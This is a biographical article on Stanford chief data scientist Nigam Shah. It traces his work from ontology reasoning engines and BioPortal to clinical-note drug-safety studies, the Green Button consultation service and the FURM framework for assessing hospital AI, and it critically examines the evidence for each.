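# Nigam Shah: from medical training in India to chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care

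## Medical school, a PhD on yeast and ontology work at Stanford, 1999–2011

Nigam Shah is the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, the network of hospitals and clinics that belongs to Stanford University, where he is also a professor of medicine and biomedical data science. He qualified as a doctor in India, then moved to the United States and took up biomedical informatics, the study of how to represent, store and analyse biological and medical information by computer. He has co-founded three companies and the Coalition for Health AI, a US group that writes guidance for AI in health care.

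Much of his later work draws on electronic health records, which contain patients' diagnoses, tests, prescriptions, bills and clinicians' notes. Researchers use these records for observational studies, which compare patients as their doctors treated them, without assigning treatments at random. Such studies are prone to confounding, in which a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, creating a false link between them or distorting a real one. For example, if doctors give a new drug mostly to their sickest patients, the drug can appear to cause deaths that the illness caused.

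His early work was on ontologies and reasoning engines and had little to do with patients. An ontology is a structured vocabulary that names the concepts of a field and states how they relate, for example that a heart attack is a kind of heart disease. A reasoning engine is a program that uses explicit logical rules to draw conclusions from stored facts. Given that ontology and the fact that a patient had a heart attack, the program can conclude that the patient has had heart disease, even if nobody wrote that down.

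### From Baroda to Penn State

Shah earned his MBBS, the degree that qualifies doctors in India, from Baroda Medical College in 1999. That date and those of his later training come from his profile at Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Nigam H. Shah, MBBS, PhD*. On the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024), he said only that he "was going to be" an orthopedic surgeon, though some profiles call him a former one.

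A family friend, Dilip Desai, talked him out of it. Desai had earned a PhD in the United States in the 1970s and had known Shah since he was a baby. He thought Shah was good at logical thinking and told him to apply for a doctorate. If Shah disliked it after a year, he could go home and "be a carpenter", which was Desai's name for an orthopedic surgeon. Shah found this hard to argue with, since he had little to lose by trying.

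He applied in 2000, when the Human Genome Project was reaching the mainstream news, and became keen to use computation to understand biology. He entered a molecular medicine programme at Penn State, then lobbied his committee to let him switch to bioinformatics, though Stanford still lists his 2005 PhD under molecular medicine. His thesis was a reasoning engine for yeast biology. When he finished, members of the committee told him that people with medical degrees who build reasoning engines should go to Stanford.

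### HyBrow

Shah built the reasoning engine at Penn State with Stephen Racunas and Nina Fedoroff, and they published it as HyBrow, short for Hypothesis Browser. Databases at the time mostly stored conclusions. An expert read the literature, decided how a biological process worked and entered the accepted version. The abstract of a National Science Foundation grant to Penn State for such tools, reproduced on the grants database Grantome, says that knowledge entered this way is frozen, and that curators generally leave out the observation that contradicts the rest, which is often where a deeper understanding begins. The alternative was to store the evidence, let a biologist test a hypothesis against it, and report both support and contradictions for the biologist to weigh.

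Racunas, Shah and Fedoroff set out the method in *A Contradiction-Based Framework for Testing Gene Regulation Hypotheses*. The user first writes a hypothesis as a series of events in a formal grammar, a fixed set of rules for forming statements. Each event has a subject, a verb and an object, and can include a context such as a place in the cell, a time or an experimental treatment. "Protein A induces gene B, in the nucleus" would be one event. A subject or object can itself be an event. The genes, proteins and verbs can come from existing ontologies, which keeps users from giving the same thing different names.

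The program then uses patterns from the ontology to fill in events that the hypothesis needs but the user left out, whether because they forgot, were unfamiliar with the system or wanted to stay at a high level. Next, it checks every event, stated or filled in, for contradictions with the stored data.

Let $H$ be the set of all hypotheses that the grammar can generate. An evaluation rule assigns true or false to each member of $H$, and the members it marks false form its forbidden set. Every useful piece of data therefore rules out some hypotheses in $H$. The framework excludes rules that contradict every hypothesis or none, since they cannot separate one hypothesis from another.

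How an event meets the data is easiest to see in the authors' own example, "A induces B", meaning that gene A switches gene B on. The data are microarray measurements, which show how much messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, a cell is making. Three patterns fit the claim:

- A and B both rise.
- A stays level and B rises.
- A and B both fall.

A falling while B rises does not fit the definition, but all other genes can change in any way. The paper stresses that this is only one way to define the event, and that a stricter version could add numerical thresholds or time delays. As it stands, the test is lenient and would pass two genes that rise together because a third gene drives both, which is an example of confounding.

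The framework partly addresses that by also tracking how the measurements change over time. If they start outside the expected pattern and then come to fit it, the program classifies the system as "controlled" by the proposed mechanism. If they stop fitting, it withdraws that classification. Data that fit throughout support only the weaker classification of "de-facto control", because a system that never left the expected pattern gives no sign that anything was holding it there. Data that never fit contradict the claim of control.

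Hypotheses that survive get a rank. The program finds the best-supported path through each hypothesis and scores it by the least-supported event on that path, on the principle that a chain of inferences is only as strong as its weakest link. For a hypothesis with a single path of $n$ events, the score is

$$V = \min(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$$

where $s_i$ is the support for event $i$. Take two hypotheses of three events each, with invented support scores. The first has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the second 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.70 against about 0.57, but its score is 0.3 and the second's is 0.5, so the second ranks higher. That seems right for a causal chain, where two well-documented steps are no help if the step between them never happens.

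In *HyBrow*, Racunas, Shah and colleagues (2004) tried the prototype on the galactose network of baker's yeast, the genes that let yeast take in and digest the sugar galactose. The program could check whether alternative hypotheses about the network were consistent with its stored data. This was a small proof of concept on a network biologists already knew well. Soldatova and Rzhetsky note in *Representation of research hypotheses* that HyBrow's literature data were coarse-grained and came mainly from one source, the Yeast Proteome Database. They still adopted HyBrow's way of representing hypotheses for Adam, a laboratory robot that generates and tests its own hypotheses about yeast genes.

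Some years later, Callahan, Dumontier and Shah (2011) rebuilt the idea as *HyQue*, using web standards for linked data, and published scoring rules adapted from HyBrow's. For an "induces" event, the program adds a point if the actor is a protein or RNA, another if the target is a gene, and so on up to five, with deductions for mismatches. The claim that the protein Gal4p induces the gene GAL1 scored four out of five, or 0.8. It lost the fifth point because the program's data did not identify Gal4p as a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, although Gal4p is a textbook example of one.

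HyQue also dropped HyBrow's weakest-link rule. It adds the scores of events joined by "and", so two events scoring 0.8 each get 1.6 and beat a single event at 0.8. A hypothesis can therefore score higher by including more events, which seems a step back, though HyQue gives no score to such a combination if the data cannot settle one of its events.

### Proofreading Reactome

A hypothesis checker's results depend on the facts it uses. A larger collection can supply more facts, but that collection also has to be checked. In *A case study in pathway knowledgebase verification*, Racunas, Shah and Fedoroff (2006) checked Reactome, a database of human biological pathways written by expert biologists. A pathway is a series of reactions in which the products of one are used in the next. Racunas conceived the theory and developed the tests, and Shah programmed the tests and compiled the results.

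The earliest public release, release 10, held 55 pathways of the kind they could test, with 742 events in total. Eight pathways were incomplete because some event needed an ingredient that no earlier event produced. Eight were inconsistent because two parts of the database gave the same events in opposite orders. In the pathway for the amino acid ornithine, for instance, the listing put a reaction that consumes citrulline directly before the reaction that makes it, while a separate field had them in the right order. Four pathways had gaps, where an event that produced a missing ingredient was in the database but had not been included in the pathway. Few events were faulty. Incompleteness accounted for 14 (about 2% of the total), inconsistency for 23 (about 3%) and gaps for 5 (under 1%). But the number of affected pathways matters more, because one bad event can stop a program tracing a pathway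 from end to end.

Some of these figures favor Reactome. The database did not track where catalysts came from, so the authors assumed that every catalyst was present; otherwise every pathway would have failed the completeness test. They also had to assume that each reaction was correct, because Reactome did not store the experiments behind it, so a pathway could pass every test and still be biologically wrong.

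Inconsistencies declined steadily over the next four releases, while incompleteness grew as curators added newer pathways. The Reactome team corrected specific errors and added the scripts to its pre-release checks. In Shah's doctoral line of work, this has the clearest record of practical use by other people.

### Musen's centre and the naming problem

Shah went to Stanford in 2005 as a postdoctoral researcher with Mark Musen. He finished that training in 2007, stayed on as a research scientist and joined the faculty in 2011. Musen led the National Center for Biomedical Ontology, one of a group of computing centres funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The centre's job was to build a portal to catalogue the standard terminologies and ontologies of biology and medicine. Hundreds already existed, in different formats and with overlapping contents.

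The portal, BioPortal, began as a project in 2005, and its public site opened in 2008, according to Vendetti, Harris and colleagues (*BioPortal*, 2025). Visitors can search for a term across all the ontologies at once and follow mappings, which link a concept in one ontology to a matching or related concept in another.

Most datasets didn't use the catalogued names, so the catalogue alone was no help with them. Researchers described their data in ordinary prose, and tagging the datasets by hand was slow, dull work with no immediate reward. In response, the centre developed the Annotator, a web service that takes in text and returns the ontology concepts mentioned in it. Shah conceived the project and Clement Jonquet built the service, according to *Comparison of concept recognizers for building the Open Biomedical Annotator* (Shah, Bhatia and colleagues, 2009).

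The Annotator first matches the text against a dictionary of names and synonyms pooled from the ontologies, which had 7.6 million terms for 4 million concepts in the 2009 version. It then adds related concepts. If a dataset's description mentions melanoma, the service can look up melanoma in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, find that it is a kind of skin neoplasm, and add that tag too. A researcher who later searches for skin neoplasms will find the dataset, even though its description doesn't contain the phrase. The service can also follow mappings between ontologies, from melanoma in one to melanoma in another.

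In *Ontology-driven indexing of public datasets for translational bioinformatics* (2009), Shah, Jonquet and colleagues applied the method to about a million records from PubMed, the index of biomedical papers. Direct matching produced 31 million tags, and expansion raised the total to 175 million. Expansion presumably multiplies wrong matches too, so the accuracy of the direct matching matters a good deal.

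To choose a matching program, the team compared the University of Michigan's Mgrep with MetaMap, a US National Library of Medicine program that many in the field regarded as the gold standard. They drew 200 random lines from each of four sources, and four experts marked the tags right or wrong. The table gives precision, the share of tags that were right.

| Source of text | Biological processes, Mgrep | Biological processes, MetaMap | Diseases, Mgrep | Diseases, MetaMap |
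|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial records | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Radiology image captions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Gene-expression datasets | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Medline abstracts | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Mgrep did better than MetaMap in seven of the eight comparisons, though its precision ranged from excellent to very poor. The lowest figure, for diseases in Medline abstracts, may partly reflect a small sample, since Mgrep found only 22 disease concepts there. Speed was the deciding factor, as Mgrep processed a fifth of the US clinical trials registry in 7 seconds, while MetaMap took over 8 minutes. Mgrep also accepted dictionaries from any ontology, whereas MetaMap depended on one particular collection.

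The comparison did not measure recall, the share of the concepts present in the text that a program finds, and the team had no reliable way to estimate it. MetaMap probably had higher recall. Shah and colleagues write that it found about four times as many concepts as the Annotator, but their own counts show roughly twice as many with three of the four dictionaries and slightly fewer with the fourth. The evidence supports the view that the Annotator was a fast tagger whose tags were mostly right on most sources, but it does not show how much the Annotator missed. Shah later applied this kind of fast term matching to clinicians' notes.

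### Which ontology to use

The centre offered more than 200 ontologies, and researchers kept asking it which one suited their data. *Building a biomedical ontology recommender web service* (Jonquet, Musen and Shah, 2010) describes the Ontology Recommender, which automated the answer. Shah had the idea, and Jonquet again designed and built the service. It runs a user's text through the Annotator and scores each ontology by the tags it contributes: 10 points for a concept's preferred name, 8 for a synonym and 7 for a concept reached through a mapping from another ontology.

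The paper's example is a sentence describing melanoma as a tumour of melanocytes, the pigment cells, which are found in the skin, bowel and eye. The cancer institute's thesaurus scores 35 points: 10 for "melanoma", 10 for "melanocyte", 8 for "tumor" as a synonym of neoplasm and 7 for "eye" through a mapping. An anatomy ontology scores 25 (10 for the eye, 8 for the bowel and 7 for melanocytes through a mapping). A human disease ontology, which matches only "melanoma", scores 10.

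This raw score measures coverage. Counting the mappings also measures connectivity, because it favours ontologies that many others link to. A third option divides the score by the number of concepts in the ontology, so that large ontologies don't outrank small, specialised ones just because of their size.

Three research groups each scored the results from 1 to 5 on a set of keywords and a longer text. Plain coverage averaged 4.4 across the six tests. Adding the mappings lowered the average to 4.0, with lower scores in five of the six tests, and increased the response time for 1,000 words from 15 seconds to about an hour. Dividing plain coverage by ontology size averaged 3.0. This found some small ontologies that plain coverage had missed, including one that the Johns Hopkins evaluators had written, but it produced mostly noise in other tests. Under every setting, the service missed certain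 ontologies that the evaluators expected, including RxNorm, a standard list of drug names. Three groups is a small sample, but plain coverage, the simplest method, was fairly clearly the best. Both services are still running. Martínez-Romero, Jonquet and colleagues introduced the enhanced version of the Recommender, without Shah, in *NCBO Ontology Recommender 2.0* (2017).

### What Shah expected in 2005

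Shah had joined Musen because he thought the naming problem was the last obstacle. He told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that in 2005 he "honestly believed" that researchers would find a way to turn medical data into structured knowledge bases, and that scientists would all start publishing facts as well as prose. He expected that once the centre had done its part, programs would have something to reason over "in like two years".

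Scientists continued to publish in prose. The Annotator in a way already allowed for this, since it attaches concepts to text after somebody has written it. The AI systems that came to dominate the field learn from the prose directly. A language model is an AI system trained to predict sequences of words or other symbols, which can then generate text or represent records as numbers. Shah explains the principle with an imaginary world that has only two sentences, "Where are we going" and "Where are we at". After "where are we", the chance that the next word is "going" is one in two. A real model estimates such chances from billions of documents, without anyone having to write down a rule or a fact for it.

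Even so, Shah said in 2024 that ontologies "will make a comeback". He argued that medical terminologies already hold a great deal of knowledge in compact form, and that a model that could take it in directly would not have to use computing power to relearn it from text. He pointed to graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items, as an early sign, but granted that how to feed a terminology into a language model's training correctly was still a research question. The argument about saving computing power weakens as training gets cheaper, unless the structured knowledge also makes the model more accurate, which Shah did not claim.

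Ontologies have remained in use as working infrastructure. Vendetti and colleagues report that by March 2025 BioPortal held 1,549 ontologies and handled about 159 million automated requests a month, many from software that clinical researchers use to fill in trial forms with standard terms. Its developers have also begun converting the ontologies into linked graphs that other teams can prepare for AI applications, which is closer to the comeback Shah has in mind. But most of the uses they describe involve labelling and connecting data, which is less ambitious than the reasoning over published facts that he went to Stanford to make possible.

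## Professor and company founder, 2011–2021

After he joined the Stanford faculty in 2011, Shah moved from ontologies to patients' records. He was still an assistant professor in June 2015, according to Goldman's Stanford news story *Some heartburn drugs may boost risk of heart attack, study finds* (2015). By November 2019 he was an associate professor and associate chief information officer for data science at Stanford Health Care, the titles on his slides for the talk *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (2019). He was a full professor by September 2021, according to Armitage's *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments* (2021). His main honours, listed in HLTH Forward Podcast's *Better Data. Better Care*, are the American Medical Informatics Association's New Investigator Award (2013) and election to the American College of Medical Informatics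 (2015), the American Society for Clinical Investigation (2016) and the Association of American Physicians (2026).

### Turning clinicians' notes into data

Drug trials usually involve a few thousand people, so rarer harms often emerge only after a drug goes on sale. To find them, regulators have relied mainly on voluntary reports. Hospital notes cover far more patients but are written in prose. In *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, LePendu, Iyer and colleagues (2012), working with Shah, used the Annotator's fast term matching to turn the notes of more than a million Stanford patients into data that a program could count.

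The program looks for 2.8 million terms, and it processed 9 million notes in about seven hours on one ordinary computer. It then applies negation rules so that phrases such as "no sign of heart attack" don't count as heart attacks. It uses ontologies to merge different names for the same thing, such as omeprazole and its brand name Prilosec, which reduces the terms to about 30,000 concepts. Finally, it puts each patient's first mention of each concept in date order. A patient counts as a possible case of harm if the notes mention rheumatoid arthritis, then the painkiller Vioxx, then a heart attack, but not if the heart attack came before the Vioxx.

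Vioxx made a convenient test because it had left the market in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. These are the counts for patients with rheumatoid arthritis:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 339 | 1,221 |
| No Vioxx | 1,488 | 11,031 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a heart attack in the two rows, and a value of 1 means no difference:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{339 \times 11{,}031}{1{,}221 \times 1{,}488} \approx 2.06$$

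The team got 1.52 when it used mainly diagnosis codes instead of the notes, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.87 to 2.67, was too wide to establish any risk. The codes included only 16 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients.

So the notes contained a signal that the codes missed. But by this count more than a fifth of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, which looks too high. Notes often mention a relative's heart attack, or one that the doctor is trying to rule out, and the team was only beginning to filter out family history. When LePendu and colleagues assumed a 20% false positive rate, the odds ratio fell to 1.43, which is still significant and closer to the 1.34 in the study they were trying to reproduce.

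The group later added a step that matched exposed patients with similar unexposed ones. According to the abstract of *Pharmacovigilance using clinical notes* (LePendu, Iyer and colleagues, 2013), the method flagged harms before an official alert in most cases, though the team could check this only for harms it already knew about. On a reference set of 28 real drug harms and 165 false ones, the method dismissed 97.5% of the false ones but caught only 39% of the real ones. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but a method that flagged nothing would have scored 85% on the same set.

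### Heartburn drugs and heart attacks

The best-known use of this method concerned proton pump inhibitors, the heartburn drugs sold under names such as Prilosec and Nexium. Some of Shah's collaborators had found in the laboratory that these drugs interfere with the production of nitric oxide, which helps keep blood vessels healthy. If the same happened in patients, people taking the drugs might have more heart attacks.

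In *Proton Pump Inhibitor Usage and the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (2015), Shah, LePendu and colleagues looked for a link between these drugs and heart attacks in two sets of patient records. One came from Stanford and covered 1.8 million patients from 1994 to 2011. The other covered 1.1 million patients of practices, mostly small, that used software from the company Practice Fusion. In the Stanford set, 70,477 adults had acid reflux, and 32,363 of them had taken a proton pump inhibitor. The team matched these with 32,099 reflux patients who had not, using age, gender, race, length of record and use of the blood thinner clopidogrel. It also matched them on the number of different drugs and diseases in each record, as a rough measure of how ill the patient was.

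The adjusted odds ratio for a heart attack was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.24) at Stanford and 1.19 (1.09 to 1.30) in the Practice Fusion records. For H2 blockers, an older class of heartburn drug, it was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.02). This comparison was important to the argument because if people with heartburn simply had worse hearts, patients on H2 blockers should have had more heart attacks too.

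The team also examined a separate study that had followed 1,503 people after a scan of their heart arteries. Those taking proton pump inhibitors at the start died of cardiovascular causes at twice the rate of the others, but there were only 58 such deaths and the confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 3.78.

David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, objected that the link could reflect confounding. He told NPR that bad diet, alcohol and smoking can all lead people to take these drugs, and that those people would have more heart attacks even without them. He had found a similar correlation in his own work but thought the drugs were probably not to blame. He still considered such studies important, because patients in ordinary care are often sicker than those in trials and take drugs for longer. His comments appear in GBH's *Data dive suggests link between heartburn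 drugs and heart attacks* (2015).

Shah and colleagues had conceded much of this. They could not control for obesity, and they noted that doctors may have mistaken some patients' heart pain for acid reflux. They wrote that only a randomised trial could justify a change in practice. On the radio, Shah went a little further and suggested that patients at high risk of a heart attack might "want to take something else", though he didn't want people to panic or stop the drugs.

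Later evidence has mostly gone against the link. The COMPASS trial randomly assigned patients on blood-thinning treatment to a proton pump inhibitor or a placebo. Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 7.9% of those on the drug and 7.6% of those on the placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.04 (0.93 to 1.15), according to the summary in *LOw-Dose RAbeprazole Therapy for Reducing Gastrointestinal Events* (2026). *Do proton pump inhibitors increase mortality?* (2020) advised caution about COMPASS because some outcomes were rare and the funding was a potential conflict of interest. The trial also does not rule out a small increase in risk, and its patients were not the general population that Shah's team had in mind.

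Chui, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Proton pump inhibitors and myocardial infarction*, offered an explanation for the pattern. They used Hong Kong records to compare each patient's heart attack risk at different times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people. In the two weeks after starting a proton pump inhibitor, patients had heart attacks at 2.30 times their usual rate. After starting an H2 blocker, the rate was 2.46 times the usual one. There is no good reason to think that H2 blockers cause heart attacks, so the most likely explanation is that doctors prescribed heartburn drugs to some patients who had early symptoms of a heart attack.

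This undercuts the H2 comparison that had made the 2015 result hard to dismiss. But it covers only the first two months of treatment, while Shah's team followed patients for about two years on average. Observational studies also continue to report links, including one with cardiac arrest in Eroglu, Coronel and Gislason (2024), *Use of proton pump inhibitors is associated with increased risk*. Still, the trial evidence favours Juurlink's reading. The text-mining method had produced a reasonable lead that was probably wrong. That is common for leads, but this one concerned drugs that 20 million Americans were taking.

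### The Green Button

Besides drug safety, old records could help doctors treat current patients. In 2011 doctors at Stanford described how they had searched past records, much of it by hand, to decide on treatment for a teenager with lupus, because no trial covered a case like hers. In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014) proposed building such a search into the health record. A doctor would press a button and see how similar patients had been treated and what happened to them.

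The idea of consulting a library of records was about 40 years old, but hospitals now held millions of records in digital form. The first working version was a consultation service instead of a button, staffed by a physician trained in informatics, a data specialist and a data scientist. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, who set it up, argued in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (2019) that records are too incomplete, and the statistics too easy to get wrong, for a doctor to use an automated tool alone.

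In one of their published requests, for example, a doctor wanted to know whether patients with a first, mildly raised result for free light chains go on to develop cancer. Free light chains are pieces of antibody in the blood, and high levels can be a sign of blood cancers such as myeloma.

Doctors emailed their requests, and the informatics physician then talked with them to define the population, intervention, comparison, outcome and time frame. Here, "mildly raised" meant 2.1 to 5.0 for kappa chains or 2.7 to 5.0 for lambda chains, with a normal ratio between the two, in an adult who had never had a blood cancer. The comparison group had normal results for both types, and the outcome was the time to a first blood cancer.

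Next, the data specialist wrote these definitions as a query for the Advanced Cohort Engine, a search engine the team had built. It stores each record as a timeline, so a query can specify the order of events as well as the events themselves. One example query in Shah's slides finds patients who had an unexplained stroke and were first diagnosed with an irregular heartbeat one to five years later. For the light-chain question, the search found 760 patients with mildly raised results and 1,012 with normal ones.

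The data scientist then compared how long the two groups stayed free of blood cancer. Patients with raised results did worse, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). It held up after matching on propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient belongs to the exposed group, given what is in the record:

$$e(x) = P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{record} = x)$$

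Comparing patients with similar scores evens out the recorded differences between the groups, but it may not even out differences missing from the record, such as smoking that no doctor wrote down.

The doctor received a written report and discussed it with the team in person. The published summary of this case omits how many patients developed cancer. A doctor would need that number before worrying anyone, because a statistically significant difference can still be small.

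The statistical checks drew heavily on the work of Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international network whose members put their records into a common format so that the same analysis can run at many sites. Shah co-wrote a 2015 paper presenting the network, and his group joined several of its studies, including ones on diabetes drugs and on patients in hospital with covid-19. A poster by Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2019), *Delivering on-demand evidence via an informatics consultation service*, lists the network's data format and diagnostics among the service's tools. The team also used negative controls, which are pairs of drugs and outcomes with no known link, so an analysis that finds effects there has something wrong with it.

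### The first 100 requests

The service's pilot ran from 2017 to August 2019, although Shah's lab dates the service to 2018. The pilot provided 150 consultations, according to Shah's slides. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) reported on the first 100 requests, which came from 53 users. The team completed 83 of them, and the rest failed for reasons such as missing data or too few similar patients.

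The median turnaround was five days, and 19 reports took 48 hours or less. (Armitage wrote for Stanford that results typically came back within 72 hours, which fits the later requests better than the whole set.) The estimated cost was $550 per consultation, based on a team handling 20 requests a week. The pilot averaged one or two a week, so its actual cost per consultation must have been far higher.

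Ten of the 83 consultations changed patient care, according to the doctors who requested them. Fifty-two guided further research, and 27 led to no clear action. In one of the ten, the team examined about 16,000 results for procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection. At the cut-off in use, a high result was not associated with finding bacteria in the blood, and the hospital stopped using the test to decide on blood cultures in patients who might come off antibiotics.

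Another case concerned a child with a rare inflammation of the nerves. Shah told Armitage that more than 100 similar cases showed steroids to be effective, and that the doctors therefore held off on extensive tests. But according to the paper, the 118 similar patients had received various treatments, including steroids, antibiotics and painkillers, and these findings, together with further clinical workup, pointed to an illness following a virus. The child improved on steroids, but a descriptive summary of a small group could not have shown that steroids worked better than the alternatives.

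Callahan and colleagues tested how far doctors could trust the service's answers. They ran their method on drugs and outcomes with no known link, and it wrongly reported an effect in 27 of 137 pairs from one reference set (20%) and 7 of 42 from another (17%). A conventional significance test should do so about 5% of the time. They also repeated treatment comparisons on insurance claims covering tens of millions of people. The results agreed with the original ones for 68% of outcomes in one claims database and 74% in the other. Shah pointed out that randomised trials agree with each other about as often, but his team cites a range of 67% to 87% for trials, which puts the service near the bottom. Agreement between databases also does little to rule out confounding, because both can share the same bias.

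Nearly all users said they would recommend the service, and 24 of the 53 used it again, but these were doctors who had chosen to try it. The largest open question, listed first in Shah's slides, was whether such a service changes what happens to patients, and the pilot was not designed to answer it.

Shah Lab's *Dr. Nigam H. Shah, MBBS, PhD* also claims that this was the only bedside consultation service of its kind in the United States and that congressional testimony cited it, but doesn't name the hearing or the witness. The claim that it was the only one is hard to establish, and can't apply to the period since 2021, when a company began offering the service to other hospitals. The HLTH Forward profile describes the service as "one of the earliest".

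### Three companies

Shah co-founded that company, Atropos Health, which licensed the technology from Stanford. He had also co-founded Kyron and Prealize Health. Prealize, originally called Cardinal Analytx Solutions, predicted which people were heading for serious and expensive illness and sold the predictions mainly to health insurers. Shah's lab says the three companies raised over $100 million in total but gives no breakdown.

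Atropos grew out of the consultation service. By September 2021 it was providing consultations to Stanford Health Care and selling them to other medical institutions, while Stanford kept the search engine free for noncommercial use. The company then automated much of the work. In promoting a podcast interview with Shah, Atropos Health credits automation and language models with cutting the time to produce evidence from nine months to one day. The nine months presumably refers to a conventional research study, since Shah's team at Stanford had already cut the median to five days without language models. Compared with those five days, the service is about five times faster. The larger gain is probably in the number of questions it can answer, because a manual service is limited by its staff.

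Automation doesn't reduce confounding, though, and it makes the error rate matter more. At the pilot's error rate, 1,000 comparisons of treatments that don't differ would produce 170 to 200 false findings. In 2019, Shah and his colleagues wanted an expert involved in every answer, and automation also moves away from that position. But Shah was already wondering that November whether the analyses could be "always on".

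On NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he repeated a campus joke that spinning out a company is part of getting tenure at Stanford. He said he learned to think about the business side of a problem by founding companies. He thought the discipline of businesspeople was worth learning for anyone who wants a solution to work at scale, even if scientists and doctors might make fun of them. He also agreed with his hosts that academics need what start-ups call product-market fit, a solution to a problem that somebody actually has. The consultation service is a fair example, since it started from questions doctors were already asking.

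Arsenal Capital, a private equity firm that invests in health care, lists Shah as a senior advisor and a member of its Digital and AI Advisory Board in its profile *Nigam Shah*. He has also sat on the medical advisory board of Curai Health, an online primary care company, according to The Org's profile *Nigam Shah*. His lab's biography discloses nine patents and the three companies, but not what shares he holds or what he earns from them. These interests matter more because when Shah became chief data scientist in March 2022, with responsibility for the hospital's AI reviews, Stanford Health Care was already getting consultations through a company he had co-founded.

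## Chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, 2022–2026

Shah started as chief data scientist on 1 March 2022. He reports to Michael Pfeffer, chief information officer of both Stanford Health Care and the medical school, according to Armitage's *Stanford Health Care appoints inaugural chief data scientist* (2022). Shah told Armitage that people in health care had talked about AI more than they had used it, and that it was time to change that. A few months later, he said in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Whenever there’s chaos, there’s opportunity,’ says Stanford Health Care chief data scientist* that he got to write the role himself.

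Shah describes the job as getting AI into patient care in ways that are safe, ethical and worth the cost. On NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he explained his concern about cost by saying that the combined markets 500 AI companies claim for their products might exceed everything the United States spends on health care. He also gave a more personal reason for taking the job. He cited the view of a mentor, Larry Hunter, that people waste tenure if they don't use it to try something that could have got them fired before.

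The hospital created his data science team the same month and put it inside the IT department, according to the Stanford Division of Computational Medicine's *Data Science Team at Stanford Health Care*. Its engineers, product managers and data scientists therefore work alongside the people who run the network and the health record. In 2024 Stanford added a second group, GUIDE-AI, in which clinicians, data scientists and trainees help guide and evaluate the use of AI tools.

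A month into the job, Shah listed three priorities in HealthITAnalytics' *Assessing AI, Data Use Key Priorities of Stanford’s First Data Chief*. He wanted an inventory of the algorithms the hospital used, a standard way to assess them, and support for Stanford researchers building new ones. He was less worried about bias, which he called a real concern, because he thought AI was not yet used widely enough. He compared worrying about it to worrying about seat selection on the Wright brothers' first flight. That comparison was weak even in 2022, because the same article cites a 2019 study of algorithms that referred healthier white patients to care programmes at higher rates than sicker Black patients.

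### The FURM assessment

Shah worried more about whether hospitals had the capacity to act on predictions. "A prediction that doesn't change actions is useless," he told HealthITAnalytics. An algorithm may correctly identify patients who are likely to return to hospital, but this doesn't help if the hospital has nobody to look after them. He and his colleagues had reviewed 220 items of information requested in assessments of health AI models. More than half concerned the model itself, four concerned fairness and none concerned usefulness.

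His team's alternative is the FURM assessment, short for fair, useful and reliable models. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, start from the idea that an AI tool's effect depends on the model's output, the rule for acting on that output, and the capacity of staff to act. A simple calculation shows why the last of these can outweigh the first. Suppose a model flags $F$ patients a day, a share $p$ of the flags are right, and staff can follow up $C$ patients. If staff pick from the flagged patients at random, the number of correctly flagged patients they reach is about

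$$p \times \min(F, C)$$

In an invented example, a model flags 50 patients, 80% of them correctly, and staff have time to see 10. They reach 8 patients who need help. A model with 90% of its flags correct would raise that to 9, while doubling the staff time would raise it to 16.

*Implementing the FURM Framework for Ethical AI Integration in Healthcare* describes three stages of assessment: defining the problem, integrating the tool and monitoring it. The first stage covers what the tool is for and what it could be worth. Stanford's finance team projects new revenue and savings in money and staff time. Some tools also get an ethics assessment, in which the people affected give their views on benefits, burdens, fairness and whether patients should be told about the tool. The second stage covers how to connect the tool to the hospital's computers and fit it into staff's daily work. In the third,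 the team tracks whether the tool runs without faults, its output stays accurate and people act on that output. A hospital-wide process set up in 2023 determines which checks a tool needs according to its risk, and Stanford Medicine says it has adopted FURM for all its AI initiatives.

One of the tools assessed this way looks for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation, according to *Making AI Work for Health Care* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It identifies primary care patients who probably have the disease without knowing it, so that doctors can refer them to a specialist. The model went live on 15 May 2025 (Tsering, 2025, *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*).

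One example of the capacity problem is a tool that uses a language model to screen about 600 charts and find 10 to 40 patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that 81% of clinicians' feedback on the tool's suggestions was positive, and that it could save 6,570 hours of chart review a year, the work of three full-time staff. But clinicians referred only 20% of the patients they had confirmed. If both rates apply to the same patients, 100 flags lead to about 81 confirmations and 16 referrals. A model that was always right would lead to only about four more referrals.

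Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit, which made the tool's impact hard to measure. The missing unit probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since clinicians could also confirm patients who might become suitable later, and some families presumably decline. A similar tool that finds surgical patients who need a hospital physician's help got nearly the same feedback, 78% positive, and the service saw half of the confirmed patients. The two tools were about equally accurate but led to action at very different rates.

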